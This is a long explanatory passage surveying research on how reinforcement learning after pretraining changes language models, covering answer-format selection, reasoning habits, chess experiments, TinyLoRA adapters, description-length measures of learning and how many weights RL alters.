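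RL usually amplified the format that was most accurate at the start. For example, one small model started with 62 per cent of its answers in the OpenMathInstruct1 format and 28 per cent in the TinyGSM format. The TinyGSM answers were more accurate, and that format became dominant during RL. But when Zhao and colleagues doubled the amount of OpenMathInstruct1 in pretraining, the model shifted to the OpenMathInstruct1 format instead, even though the starting shares were similar and TinyGSM answers were again more accurate at the start. The final accuracy was lower than in the first run, and the researchers consider this a failure of RL.

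Scale also changed the result. A billion-parameter model trained on all three collections switched to prose during RL, although prose had been its rarest format and TinyGSM's format its most accurate. The reweighting formula does not predict such switches, because it preserves the relative frequencies of correct answers to the same problem. Pretraining determined which formats were available, but neither their frequency nor their accuracy was enough to predict which one the model would use after RL.

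The improvement went beyond format. After RL on grade-school problems alone, a billion-parameter model trained on all three collections improved from 33.4 to 43.8 per cent on MATH-500, a set of harder problems. A model trained only on TinyGSM improved from 4.8 to 9.6 per cent. Models gained more points when their pretraining had included problems similar to those in the test.

### Habits that help a model improve

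Two models of the same size can respond very differently to the same RL. In *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025) trained the base models Qwen-2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B on Countdown. Both scored low at first, but after 250 steps Qwen reached about 60 per cent and Llama only 30.

Before RL, Qwen already showed four useful habits far more often than Llama. It checked intermediate results, abandoned approaches that weren't working, set itself subgoals and worked backwards from the target. Gandhi and colleagues didn't know everything in the two models' pretraining data, so they couldn't trace where these habits came from. But they could add the habits to Llama and repeat the RL. They had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write Countdown solutions that displayed the habits, and fine-tuned Llama on them first:

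| Llama's fine-tuning before RL | Score after RL |
|---|---|
| None | About 30% |
| Empty reasoning, or meaningless filler as long as the real examples | About 30–35% |
| Solutions with all four habits | As high as Qwen's or higher |
| Wrong solutions with all four habits | The same as with correct solutions |

The filler examples show that longer answers alone didn't help. More surprisingly, the result for wrong solutions shows that Llama didn't need to see correct answers to Countdown problems. During RL, the model backtracked and checked its work more often but set fewer subgoals and worked backwards less, so RL reinforced only the habits that were useful for this puzzle.

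In another experiment, Gandhi and colleagues continued Llama's next-token training on 8.3 million tokens of mathematical web text selected because it showed the habits. After RL, this version did about as well as Qwen. A control version, trained on the same amount of text with few signs of the habits, improved little. The larger Qwen model that selected the passages rewrote both sets in the same format, so neither the format nor that model's general writing style can explain the difference.

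These results are hard to credit to a single stage. After RL, a Llama model that had the right habits scored roughly twice as high as one that lacked them. The habits could come from pretraining, a little extra next-token training or SFT, and Llama's original pretraining had not supplied enough of them. But the team tested only Countdown, where trying a calculation, checking it and starting again is a good strategy. They expect other tasks to depend on other habits.

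### Following a chess model through every stage

Chess lets researchers check each move as well as the final result. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, which also fitted the RL ceilings described earlier, pretrained models with between 5 million and 1 billion parameters on human games from the website Lichess. The models then learned through SFT to write out several possible continuations before choosing a move. The continuations came from a pretrained model instead of a chess engine. Finally, the models trained on puzzles with GRPO and earned a reward only if every move in the solution was correct. The RL experiments covered four model sizes, from 20 to 680 million parameters.

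Models with a lower pretraining loss had higher first-attempt scores after RL. The strength of the rank correlation was 0.93 at the lowest level of RL compute considered and 0.99 at the highest. The paper describes the relationship as

$$R = f(L_{\text{pt}}) + g(N, T)\,\big(\log_{10} C - \log_{10} C_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

where $R$ is the score, $L_{\text{pt}}$ the pretraining loss, $N$ the number of parameters, $T$ the number of pretraining tokens and $C$ the RL compute. $C_{\text{ref}}$ is a fixed reference amount of compute. Each tenfold increase in RL compute therefore adds $g$ to the score, and $g$ was larger for models that had seen more pretraining tokens. The formula applies only while scores are still well below their maximum.

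Pretraining raised the score after RL and made further RL more productive. Pretraining was the better use of compute when the total was small, but the best share for RL grew as the total increased. For the smallest of the four models, that share rose from 5 to 32 per cent. A billion-parameter language model trained on between 10 and 200 billion tokens of mostly mathematical text showed a similar pattern, so the relationship isn't unique to chess.

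The paper also compared the probability of the correct move before and after RL. On easy puzzles, RL mostly strengthened correct moves that were already among the model's top three. On harder ones, it more often raised a correct move from a probability below 5 per cent into the top three, but it also more often strengthened a wrong move that already ranked highly. These opposite effects help to explain why first-attempt scores rose in every model while scores with 16 attempts barely changed in the larger ones.

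The paper describes the promoted moves as nearly absent before RL, but the 5 per cent threshold is generous. A typical chess position has about thirty legal moves, so a player choosing at random would pick each one about 3 per cent of the time. A move with a probability of 4 per cent has a 48 per cent chance of appearing at least once in 16 attempts. Many of these promotions are therefore probably elicitation. The comparison also starts from the model after SFT, so it doesn't show how likely the base model was to play these moves.

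The results do count against the simpler idea that RL only sharpens the model's existing preferences. If it did, raising the probabilities from before RL to a fixed power would reproduce those after it, as in the power sampling described earlier. In chess, this fit only moderately well, and the best exponent varied considerably between positions. After RL, the models also searched a wider range of moves but no further ahead, and they still had difficulty finding continuations longer than five moves.

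### A worked example with two operations

Qu's experiment with digit strings shows how much the result of RL can depend on a small difference in the starting model. The experiment uses two operations on five-digit strings. F moves the first digit to the end, and G adds three to the first digit, starting again from 0 after 9. Applying F and then G to 73914 gives 39147 and then 69147. Applying G first gives 03914 and then 39140. Each test problem requires two to four operations and includes both F and G.

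Three small models first learned F and G separately by SFT, until they performed each almost perfectly. Some copies then also trained on 100 or 300 examples that combined the two. All of them received the same RL, and the table gives their first-attempt success rates before and after it:

| Model | No combined examples | 100 combined examples | 300 combined examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0% → 0% | 6.4% → 45.2% | 75.1% → 98.8% |
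| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | 0% → 0% | 4.6% → 31.1% | 19.2% → 86.8% |
| Gemma-3-1B | 0% → 47.6% | 54.8% → 97.9% | 96.0% → 98.9% |

In the first column, only Gemma improved. It had solved 6 of the 2,000 training prompts at least once, with 64 attempts at each. If it solved each of those 6 only once, its success rate was about 1 in 21,000. At that rate, there was a 64 per cent chance that all 9,600 attempts in the test before RL would fail. Qu gives the number of solved training prompts only for Gemma, so we can't tell whether the two Qwen models had no successes or too few to learn from.

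A hundred combined examples were enough to change the outcome for Qwen3. They raised its first-attempt success rate to only 6.4 per cent, but RL then raised it to 45.2 per cent. RL also increased coverage, the share of problems the model could solve within 64 attempts, from 18.0 to 48.2 per cent. After 300 combined examples, coverage was already 89.3 per cent before RL, and RL mostly improved first-attempt success.

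Qu also trained copies that had learned F but not G. Their success rate stayed at zero after RL, even with 100 combined examples. Copies given 300 combined examples, which were their first exposure to G, succeeded in at most 0.5 per cent of attempts before RL and between 17 and 40 per cent afterwards. Yet before RL, these copies almost always failed when asked to perform G alone. Testing skills separately can therefore miss a skill that a model has learned to use only as part of a longer solution.

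### Three regimes

Qu predicts a different effect of RL for each of the three starting points described earlier. The measure of complete solutions is closely related to coverage.

| Regime | Model before RL | Likely effect of RL |
|---|---|---|
| Amplification | Has the separate skills and sometimes produces complete solutions | Higher first-attempt scores, with little change after many attempts |
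| Composition-limited | Has the separate skills but rarely or never combines them | Wider coverage if some attempts succeed, otherwise no progress |
| Acquisition-limited | Lacks at least one necessary skill | Little or no progress without other training |

Many of the conflicting results fit this scheme. Yue and colleagues mostly tested familiar kinds of mathematics and programming problems, which the base models could already solve given enough attempts. Yuan and colleagues started with a model that had the separate skills but had not practised combining them, so RL had more to add. Zhang and colleagues' model lacked the basic skills for the second story setting when only 0.1 per cent of its pretraining data came from that setting. A few accidental successes before RL, like Gemma's, might explain why Yuan and colleagues and *Select and Improve* disagree, though neither paper establishes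 this.

Fitting past results into these regimes is easier than predicting new ones. In Qu's own experiment, all three models did equally well on the planned tests before RL, performing the separate skills almost perfectly but producing no complete solutions. RL improved one model but not the other two, and Qu found the likely reason only afterwards, from Gemma's training records. There is also no established rule for where one regime ends and the next begins.

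The separate skills seem to matter mainly because they make complete solutions easier to learn. Copies of Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 that had learned both operations but never combined them made no progress in RL, while copies that failed at G on its own but occasionally solved a whole problem improved. But the same 300 combined examples brought Qwen3 to 75.1 per cent before RL if it had already learned both operations, and to 0.3 per cent if it had learned only F.

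### From toy tasks to frontier models

Some of these results may not hold for much larger models. Zhao and colleagues trained two models on the same mixture, one with about seven times as many parameters as the other, and the two moved to different formats. In the chess study, RL sharply improved the smallest model's score with 16 attempts but barely changed the larger models' scores. Since results can differ this much between small models, there is little reason to expect exact thresholds to hold for models thousands of times larger.

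Zhang and colleagues used only one size of corpus, so their experiment can't show whether the 1 per cent threshold reflects a minimum share of the corpus or a minimum number of examples. In a corpus of 10 billion tokens, 1 per cent is about 100 million. In Mellum 2's pretraining data it would be about 106 billion, which is more than most specialised subjects could supply. If RL needs a minimum number of examples, large corpora will contain enough for a great many skills, but far fewer will qualify if it needs a minimum share.

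Qu's problems also divide clearly into F and G, and a program can check every step. A mathematical proof may have several valid routes, each requiring different skills, and choosing the right theorem may be harder than applying it. Nobody has a complete list of the skills such work needs, so it is hard to tell whether a model lacks a skill or only fails to combine the skills it has.

Frontier models are pretrained on many worked examples of combined skills, from textbooks to software repositories. They may therefore seldom start from zero as Qu's did, and RL could work more often for them than the toy experiments suggest. But developers also want them to do long projects, of which the pretraining data contains few complete records, and their attempts at these may very rarely succeed. A laboratory could investigate this by removing a skill from a large model's pretraining data and then trying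 to teach it with RL, but it would have to pretrain the model again.

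## How much information further training adds

Researchers can also test the elicitation view by measuring how much information the later stages add. If a few hundred bytes can make a base model competent at solving mathematics problems, most of the mathematics must already have been in the model.

### The superficial alignment hypothesis

*LIMA* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) proposed the best-known version of this idea, the superficial alignment hypothesis. The hypothesis is that a model learns its knowledge and capabilities "almost entirely during pretraining", and that alignment, in the paper's sense of instruction tuning and RLHF, then teaches it which of the many formats in its training data to use with people.

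To test this, they fine-tuned LLaMA 65B, a true base model, on 1,000 examples containing about 750,000 tokens, without any RL. Most of the examples came from websites such as Stack Exchange and wikiHow, and the researchers wrote others. Crowd workers then compared the resulting model, LIMA, with other assistants on 300 prompts. They judged LIMA's answer as good or better in 43 per cent of comparisons with GPT-4 and 65 per cent of those with DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with RLHF. LIMA also did better overall than Alpaca 65B, a version of the same base model fine-tuned on 52,000 examples.

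A thousand examples were therefore enough to make a base model behave much like the assistants of 2023. The experiment is weaker evidence about capabilities, because many prompts asked for things like advice, travel plans or stories, which the base model could probably write already. The judges also preferred GPT-4's answer 57 per cent of the time, and the comparison doesn't show whether that lead came from pretraining or further training.

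*Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues, 2026) objects that nobody had defined "knowledge" or "capabilities", so supporters and critics were testing different things. Supporters pointed out that a model could adapt to a task with a few examples, a few changed weights or just a good prompt. Some critics, including Lambert, took the hypothesis to mean that performance should level off after very little further training, and showed that it often keeps rising. *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) used a third definition, counting knowledge as superficial only if retraining the network's output layer could bring it out. It found that reasoning tasks needed more than that.

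### The shortest program that reaches a score

Vergara-Browne and colleagues replace the disputed terms with a length. They define the complexity of a task, given a model, as

$$C(T_\delta \mid \theta) = \min_P \{\mathrm{len}(P) : \mathrm{score}_T(P_\theta) \ge \delta\}$$

Here $T$ is the task, $\delta$ the target score, $\theta$ the model's weights and $P_\theta$ a program that can use those weights. The weights don't count towards the program's length, so the program only has to contain what the model lacks. The hypothesis is that many tasks that would otherwise require a long program need only a short one when a pretrained model is available.

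The researchers built some of these programs with a prompt containing worked examples, some with training data on which the program fine-tuned the model before answering, and some with a finished adapter. They used the model to compress the prompts and training data, so text that the model predicted well took up few bits. They counted each program's own code but not the standard software libraries it called.

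The starting models had completed the first stage of pretraining and scored between 2.6 and 29.6 per cent on GSM8K's grade-school problems. A program of 4,358 bits, or 545 bytes, raised the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model's score to 72.2 per cent. A program of about 151 kilobytes, the size of a small photograph, raised it to 78.4 per cent, and much longer programs improved it little further. A 3,992-bit program raised the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model's score for translating English into French from 22.6 to 34.4 on BLEU, which measures overlap with a human translation.

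Some of the first gain on GSM8K probably came from correcting the format of the model's output. A base model given no examples may not attempt an answer, or may keep writing after it. A short prompt can correct this without teaching the model any arithmetic, as the hypothesis predicts.

Vergara-Browne and colleagues then compared models before pretraining, after pretraining and after further training. With random weights, no program they tried got the smaller Olmo 3 model above 1.1 per cent on GSM8K. After pretraining, the best program got it to 67.6 per cent, but that program was about 5 million bits long. After all further training, the model did well with almost no program, and programs longer than about 10,000 bits made little difference. The researchers conclude that pretraining makes good performance possible and further training makes it much easier to reach. But they accept that part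 of the effect could be due to the further training having included GSM8K's own training problems.

All these lengths are upper bounds, because no procedure can guarantee finding the shortest program. The result for the 32-billion-parameter model still holds, since the 4,358-bit program exists and works. The comparison between stages is less certain, because the pretrained model may also have had a short program for 67.6 per cent that the researchers didn't find. In that case, further training shortened the program by less than it seems.

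Further training of SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter model, is also hard to describe as merely shortening a program. The pretrained version's best score was 58.4 per cent, even with programs of several gigabytes, but the model reached 82.8 per cent after further training. A program that raises the pretrained version's score to 82.8 per cent must exist, because it could contain all the weights of the finished model, about 48 billion bits at 16 bits each. Nobody knows whether a much shorter one exists.

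We also can't use the definition to calculate what share of the information came from pretraining. That would require the length of the shortest program that solves the task without any model, and Vergara-Browne and colleagues have no good way to estimate it.

### Thirteen trained numbers

RL can find far shorter descriptions than these. An ordinary LoRA adapter for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model contains about 3 million numbers even at its smallest setting. Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, designed an adapter called TinyLoRA that can shrink to a single number:

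$$W' = W + U\Sigma M V^\top, \qquad M = v_1 P_1 + v_2 P_2 + \dots + v_u P_u$$

The matrices $U$, $\Sigma$ and $V$ come from a singular value decomposition of the original matrix $W$, which splits $W$ into pairs of input and output directions and the strength of the connection between each pair. TinyLoRA keeps only the strongest few pairs, two in the main experiments. Each $P_i$ is a small random matrix that never changes. Training adjusts only the numbers $v_1$ to $v_u$, which set how much of each random matrix to mix into $M$. The adapter therefore recombines the strongest directions already in a layer.

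Several matrices can share the same trained numbers, which reduces how many an adapter needs. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model has 560 matrices to adapt, so an adapter with one number per matrix would have 560 numbers to train, or only one if all the matrices shared it.

Morris and colleagues used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on GSM8K. They call it a base model, though it had already been instruction-tuned. Training 13 parameters (26 bytes) raised its score from 76 to 91 per cent, and training 120 raised it to 95. SFT with the same numbers of parameters reached only 83 and 84 per cent.

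They attribute the difference to what the adapter must store under each method. SFT trains it to reproduce every token of an example answer, including wording irrelevant to the mathematics, and a tiny adapter soon runs out of capacity. In RL, features that lead to correct answers receive consistent reward, while the effects of irrelevant wording tend to cancel out over many attempts.

Twenty-six bytes can't hold much mathematical knowledge. If the 15-point gain is real, the model must already have contained nearly everything it needed to solve those extra problems. Morris and colleagues suggest that the adapter may change only the style of the answers, for instance by making them longer.

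### How much of the gain do small adapters recover?

The team also trained adapters on harder mathematics and averaged the scores over six benchmarks. The last column, calculated from those averages, gives the share of the gain from full training that each adapter recovered:

| Model | Before training | Adapter size | With adapter | Full training | Share of gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 40.3 | 196 numbers | 53.2 | 55.2 | 87% |
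| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 37.2 | 196 numbers | 43.7 | 59.5 | 29% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 37.2 | 392 numbers | 52.8 | 59.5 | 70% |

Morris and colleagues highlight the 87 per cent, but the same number of trained values recovered only 29 per cent of the gain in the mathematics model, and even 100,352 values recovered only 80 per cent. The two models have almost the same number of parameters, so network size can't explain the difference.

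The 87 per cent figure also has a problem with its baseline. Morris and colleagues measured only the score with the adapter themselves. They took the scores before training and after full training from *SimpleRL-Zoo* (Zeng, Huang and colleagues, 2025), the project whose models Yue and colleagues had tested. *SimpleRL-Zoo* lists exactly these scores for Qwen2.5-7B, the base model without instruction tuning. If Morris and colleagues started from the instruction-tuned model, as their label indicates, the calculation compares results from two different starting points. The mathematics row also uses borrowed scores, but there the model names in the two papers match, and *SimpleRL-Zoo* lists that model as a base model.

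This also helps explain why the paper gives two GSM8K scores for the untrained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct: 76 per cent in the experiment with 13 numbers, and 88.2 per cent, the borrowed score of the base model, in the table of harder benchmarks. Training 13 numbers raised the first score by 15 points. In the harder training run, a model with 13 trained numbers scored 91.8 per cent on GSM8K, only 3.6 points above the borrowed score.

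Instruction tuning is unlikely to have lowered a model's score on grade-school problems by 12 points. The prompt or the required answer format may have made the 76 per cent score too low. If so, some of the gain came from learning to give answers in a form the grader accepted.

*How Low Can You Go* (2026) tested TinyLoRA on more families of models, this time including the true base version of Qwen2.5-7B. With only a few trained numbers, the Qwen model kept a large part of the gain from ordinary LoRA, at least when the score was an average over four sampled answers. When the model always chose its most likely next token, its score before training was higher and it had less to gain. Part of the improvement from RL may therefore have come from choosing answers to which the model already assigned a high probability, as in the power sampling described earlier.

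The smallest adapters changed the scores of Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and DeepSeek-7B on the two main benchmarks by at most 1.9 points. Yet Zeng and colleagues had roughly doubled Llama-3.1-8B's average score, from 10.6 to 22.0 per cent, with full RL on similar data. So RL can improve a Llama model a great deal, but apparently not by training only a handful of parameters.

The models' earlier training may explain this. Zeng and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-7B already checked its work and tried alternatives before RL, and did so about as often afterwards. In Llama-3.1-8B, checking its work and trying out several cases became three to four times as common during RL. Perhaps a Qwen model needs little further training because it already has the right habits, whereas a Llama model has to develop them. Morris and colleagues mention another possibility, that Qwen's pretraining data contained problems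 similar to those in the benchmarks. Either way, the success of a tiny adapter on one model is weak evidence of how much further training another model would need.

### Measuring what a model absorbs

A short description can be easier to find in one model than another, so it would help to measure learning as it happens. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (Donoway, Joren and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to do this for SFT. The method is meant to show whether fine-tuning teaches a new ability or elicits an existing one, even if both cases have the same score before training and the same score after it.

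Suppose Alice and Bob have identical copies of a model and the same list of questions, but only Alice has the answers. She sends them to Bob one at a time, using a code based on the model's predictions. An answer to which the model gives a probability of one half costs one bit, and an answer to which it gives one eighth costs three. After each answer, both of them train their copies on it, so later answers become cheaper to send. Excess description length (EDL) is the total cost minus what the final model would need for the same number of new answers:

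$$\mathrm{EDL} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(\theta_{i-1}; x_i, y_i) - n\,L_{\text{test}}(\theta^*)$$

The first term adds up the loss $\ell$ on each answer $y_i$ to a question $x_i$, measured just before the model trains on that answer. $L_{\text{test}}(\theta^*)$ is the final model's average loss on new answers. If the answers are random, the model may memorise them but can't predict new ones any better, so EDL is about zero.

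For example, take two models that learn to answer yes-or-no questions by an unfamiliar rule. Each answer costs 1 bit at first and 0.1 bits once the model has worked out the rule. One model works it out after 5 examples and the other after 60. The first absorbs 5 × 0.9 = 4.5 bits and the second 60 × 0.9 = 54 bits, even though both end up equally good. Divided by the number of training examples, EDL changes as follows:

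| Training examples | Model that needs 5 examples | Model that needs 60 examples |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.9 | 0 |
| 50 | 0.09 | 0 |
| 100 | 0.045 | 0.54 |
| 1,000 | 0.0045 | 0.054 |

The values in the first column of results fall, as Donoway and colleagues expect in elicitation, where a few examples show the model which of its existing abilities to use. In teaching, they expect EDL per example to rise before it falls, because the model has to see enough of a subject before it can generalise. They recommend scoring only the answer, since learning a new format can cause a brief early change that looks like part of the pattern.

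The researchers also preview results from a companion paper. Small adapters began to do worse than full fine-tuning at about 0.01 to 0.1 bits per trained number in elicitation, but only above 1 bit in teaching. When the researchers taught a model multiplication beforehand, a task that had looked like teaching began to look like elicitation, and the information needed fell by a factor of about 10 to 100. This is good support for the measure, because the researchers knew they had added the missing skill.

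But EDL can still make a new fact look like an old ability. If the task is always to give the twenty-digit code to the safe described earlier, and the model memorises it at once, the first example takes about 66 bits to encode and every later one takes almost none. EDL per example then falls steadily from the start, as in elicitation, although the model could not have guessed the code. The measure also depends on the training method, since a low learning rate makes the same ability look harder to acquire. Donoway and colleagues have not yet extended it to RL.

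### How much can one score tell a model?

In RL, the model writes the answers itself, so the new information comes from the scores. If an attempt either passes or fails, its score can carry at most one bit on average. For a success rate $p$, the average is

$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

| Success rate | Bits from a success | Average bits per attempt |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 in 10 | 3.3 | 0.47 |
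| 1 in 1,000 | 10 | 0.011 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 20 | 0.00002 |

A single pass can therefore provide many bits, but only if it was unlikely, in which case the model has to make many attempts to get one. Donoway and colleagues make a related point about labels in SFT, where one surprising example can rule out many possible rules at once and so provide much more information than the average example. That average is the label's mutual information with the rule, which can't exceed the label's own entropy, so they go too far when they suggest that it can.

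A blog post called *bits per sample* combines this with the cost of producing an attempt:

$$\frac{\text{bits}}{\text{FLOP}} = \frac{\text{samples}}{\text{FLOP}} \times \frac{\text{bits}}{\text{sample}}$$

In pretraining, the model receives feedback on every token. In RL, it may write tens of thousands of tokens before it receives one score, and for most of training that score carries little information. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) describes RL's success as puzzling for this reason.

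The Instruct variant of Mellum 2 made about 2 million attempts during RL. If each attempt had been scored only as pass or fail, the scores could have carried at most about 2 million bits in total. The model's 12 billion weights can hold about 190 billion bits at 16 bits each, nearly 100,000 times as much. *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, roughly estimates that GPT-4's pretraining stored about 3 bits in the weights per token of training data.

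RL's low information content suggests that it doesn't need a large adapter. *LoRA Without Regret* (2025), a summary of Thinking Machines' work of the same title, reports that the smallest LoRA adapters matched full training in RL on mathematics problems. In one experiment, the model made 32 attempts at each of 10,000 problems, so the scores could carry at most 320,000 bits, while the adapter had 3 million trained parameters.

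TinyLoRA shows that even these ceilings can be far too high. In the GSM8K experiment, the model went through 7,500 problems three times, making four attempts at each problem every time. The resulting 90,000 scores could carry up to 90,000 bits, but the 13-number adapter could store only 208 bits. Most of the scores must have been redundant or carried information the adapter could not store.

### Bits of selection

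Byrnes measures the contributions of imitation and RL differently, by how much each raises the probability of completing a task. An increase from $p_0$ to $p_1$ counts as $\log_2(p_1/p_0)$ bits of selection. In his invented example, imitation learning raises the chance of success from about 1 in 10<sup>100</sup> to 0.1 per cent, which counts as 322 bits. RL then raises it to 90 per cent, a 900-fold increase, which counts as about 10 bits. By this measure, imitation provides 97 per cent of the bits.

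RL's measured contribution is larger on long tasks. In the earlier example of twenty steps in a row, raising the chance of success from 1 in 10<sup>20</sup> to 36 per cent amounts to 65 bits of selection. Byrnes replies that a random network would also be much less likely to complete a long task, so imitation's contribution grows as well. His reply is fair, but it means the comparison depends heavily on the choice of starting point.

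A network with random weights almost never writes a sentence, so any measure that starts there attributes a very large share of the result to learning ordinary language. Suppose it takes 1,000 bits to select a student's physics exam answer from random keystrokes, and that knowing English provides 900 of them and knowing physics provides 100. English would account for 90 per cent of the answer, but that doesn't mean the physics course hardly mattered. If we started from a student who could already write, physics would account for all of the remaining 100 bits.

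Byrnes also separates the number of bits from their practical importance. He is less cautious in estimating that if RLVR used half of all training compute, it might supply only 0.01 per cent of the information and, unless the learning rates were very different, a similar share of the changes to the weights. The share of weight changes doesn't follow from the share of information. A score that carries only one bit can strengthen or weaken every token in a long answer, so it can change the weights much more than its information content suggests.

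### Small changes and hard searches

Further training may have a decisive effect even if it adds very little information. For example, a chess program might score each possible move and play the one with the highest score. Changing one sign in the code would make it play the lowest-scoring move instead. That change takes one bit to describe and leaves nearly all the program's chess knowledge in place, but the program would then lose almost every game.

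Small improvements can also compound over a long task. Raising the chance of getting one step right from 90 to 99.9 per cent amounts to only 0.15 bits of selection. But in a task of a hundred such steps, where any mistake means failure, it raises the chance of success from about 1 in 38,000 to 90 per cent.

The length of a program also doesn't measure the work of finding it. Vergara-Browne and colleagues explicitly count only the finished program, not the procedure that produced it. TinyLoRA's 208 bits allow about 4 × 10<sup>62</sup> adapters, far too many to try one by one. Morris and colleagues found a good one because RL used the results of earlier attempts to guide later changes. Each run took 90,000 attempts, and they also had to try several learning rates.

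Sometimes a small adapter is easier to find by first training a large one. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) uses TinyLoRA to prove guarantees about how well a trained model will do on new problems. Such proofs give stronger guarantees when the change to the model has a short description, because there are fewer short descriptions, so it is less likely that any of them fits the training problems by luck.

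The investment firm Bridgewater (2026) describes the method behind this work, Progressive RLVR. It reports that running RL directly with very few trained parameters often gives poor results because the scores contain too little feedback. The method therefore first trains a teacher with no limit on its size, then distils what the teacher has learned into an adapter of a few kilobytes. Finding this adapter still required a full-sized model and a complete RL run.

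Program length also doesn't account for running time. A short chess program could play perfectly by examining every possible continuation to the end of the game, but no computer could finish the calculation. Likewise, a short program could search through every possible proof in a formal system until it found the right one. If RL taught a model to find the same proofs in a few minutes, the gain would have great practical value, but a measure based only on length could miss it.

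*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) studies RL with random rewards, where the scores don't depend on whether an answer is right. It proves that such scores can't give the model any information about correctness, because training would go the same way whatever the correct answers were. If a model still improves, it must be getting better at using the information it already has. The amount of information in the reward therefore sets no simple limit on how much a model's performance can change.

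The distinction between a short program and an easy search also matters for safety. Donoway and colleagues warn that people with few resources may be able to elicit a latent ability with little data and computing power. But even a short program may take a large laboratory to find. Once someone has published it, however, anyone with the same model can use it without repeating the search. For TinyLoRA's smallest successful adapter, that means copying 26 bytes.

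## What changes inside the network, and whether the change can be moved

An adapter is easy to copy or remove because a developer trains it as a separate part. Most further training changes the network's own weights instead. If the modular split is right, and a thin layer directs the base model's skills, researchers should still be able to find that layer and remove it or move it to another model.

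### A wrapper over intact skills

In *Mechanistically Analyzing the Effects of Fine-Tuning on Procedurally Defined Tasks*, Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) looked for such a layer in small networks whose skills they knew in advance. They pretrained one network on simple tasks with strings of letters, such as counting how often a given letter appeared. Almost all the counting problems were about the letter a, and only one in a thousand was about b.

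They then fine-tuned the network to count b's, using strings that always contained exactly one more b than a. The network could learn to count b's, or it could keep counting a's and add one. For a string with four a's and one b, the first method gives 1 and the second gives 5. After fine-tuning, the network did well only on strings that kept the pattern, so it had evidently learned to count a's and add one.

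After learning its new task, the network was much worse at counting a's, as if it had lost the older skill. But when Jain and colleagues deleted between 5 and 15 neurons, it could count a's again and became worse at the new task. A linear probe, a simple classifier that reads a network's internal values, could also recover the number of a's. Jain and colleagues call the few neurons a wrapper because they changed what the network did with its count without changing the counting itself.

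The team also retrained fine-tuned networks on the original task to see how quickly the skill came back. Networks that had practised both letters in pretraining needed between 100 and 1,000 training steps. The network with the shortcut needed about 3,000, compared with 4,500 for a control that had started out counting b's. The abstract's phrase "only a few gradient steps" therefore understates the retraining needed, and the speed-up was smallest in the case where deleting neurons had revealed a wrapper.

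The result was clearer in small language models that wrote short stories. The team fine-tuned these models to stop including plot twists, then trained them to write twists again. At the start of this retraining, one of the fine-tuned models and a control model whose pretraining had contained no twists each included a twist in 12 per cent of their stories. After 30 steps, the fine-tuned model included one in 56 per cent of its stories and the control in 31 per cent.

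Jain and colleagues warn that later fine-tuning could strip away safety training in the same way. Their experiments are less direct evidence about where abilities come from. They used supervised fine-tuning at learning rates 10 to 100 times lower than in pretraining, and the higher of these rates changed the networks more. They also mostly tested whether fine-tuning destroys an old skill. Finding that an old skill is only hidden does not show that a new skill existed in some form before fine-tuning.

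### How many weights RL changes

Nobody has a full list of the skills in a large model, so researchers often start by comparing its weights before and after training. Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, did this for published models trained with RL or with preference methods such as DPO. Between 68.5 and 96 per cent of the weights stayed the same, compared with only 6 to 15 per cent after SFT. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which DeepSeek trained with RL directly from a base model, kept 86 per cent of its 671 billion weights unchanged, so about 94 billion changed.

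The changed weights are spread across nearly every layer and matrix, so they don't form a distinct part of the network. The changes also reach more than 99 per cent of the maximum possible rank, which means they can alter a layer's output in almost every independent direction. This is compatible with TinyLoRA's success with 13 numbers, because a tiny change may be enough for much of the gain even though ordinary RL makes a far more complicated one.

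In two cases, Mukherjee and colleagues repeated the training from the same starting model but updated only the weights that had changed the first time. The second model did as well as the first or slightly better, and its weights were nearly identical, so the other weights had contributed almost nothing. However, the team had to complete the first run to find out which weights to update. Two runs that differed only in their random seed each changed about 37 per cent of the weights. About 60 per cent of the weights changed in one run also changed in the other, compared with 37 per cent expected by chance, so RL doesn't simply change the same set of weights every time.

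Much of the apparent stability comes from rounding. Most developers store weights in a 16-bit format called BF16. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (2026) explains that this format can't record a change smaller than about 1/256 of the weight. A weight of 0.02 must move by about 0.00008 before its stored value changes. A typical RL step moves it by 0.000003, so that takes about 26 steps in the same direction. The training software keeps a more precise copy in which these small movements add up. *SparseRL-Sync* (2026) compared the two formats in a 30-billion-parameter model under five RL set-ups and found that the sparsity appeared when the software converted the precise copy to BF16.

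*The Path Not Taken* argues that RL does tend to avoid certain weights, and that rounding exaggerates this tendency. In its experiments, RL's changes overlapped less than chance would predict with the weights that contribute most to a matrix's strongest directions. *Sparsity Curse* (2026) adds that the share of changed weights grows as training continues. The percentage of weights left unchanged therefore depends on the number format, the learning rate and the length of training. The retraining experiment is better evidence that RL needs only some of the weights, because it kept the others fixed.

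### Formatting first, then some arithmetic

A list of changed weights doesn't show what a model has learned, so other researchers study its activations, the values it computes while processing text. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second, smaller network that learns to describe each set of activations as a combination of a few patterns, called features, from a long dictionary. Researchers work out what a feature represents by looking at the text that activates it most.

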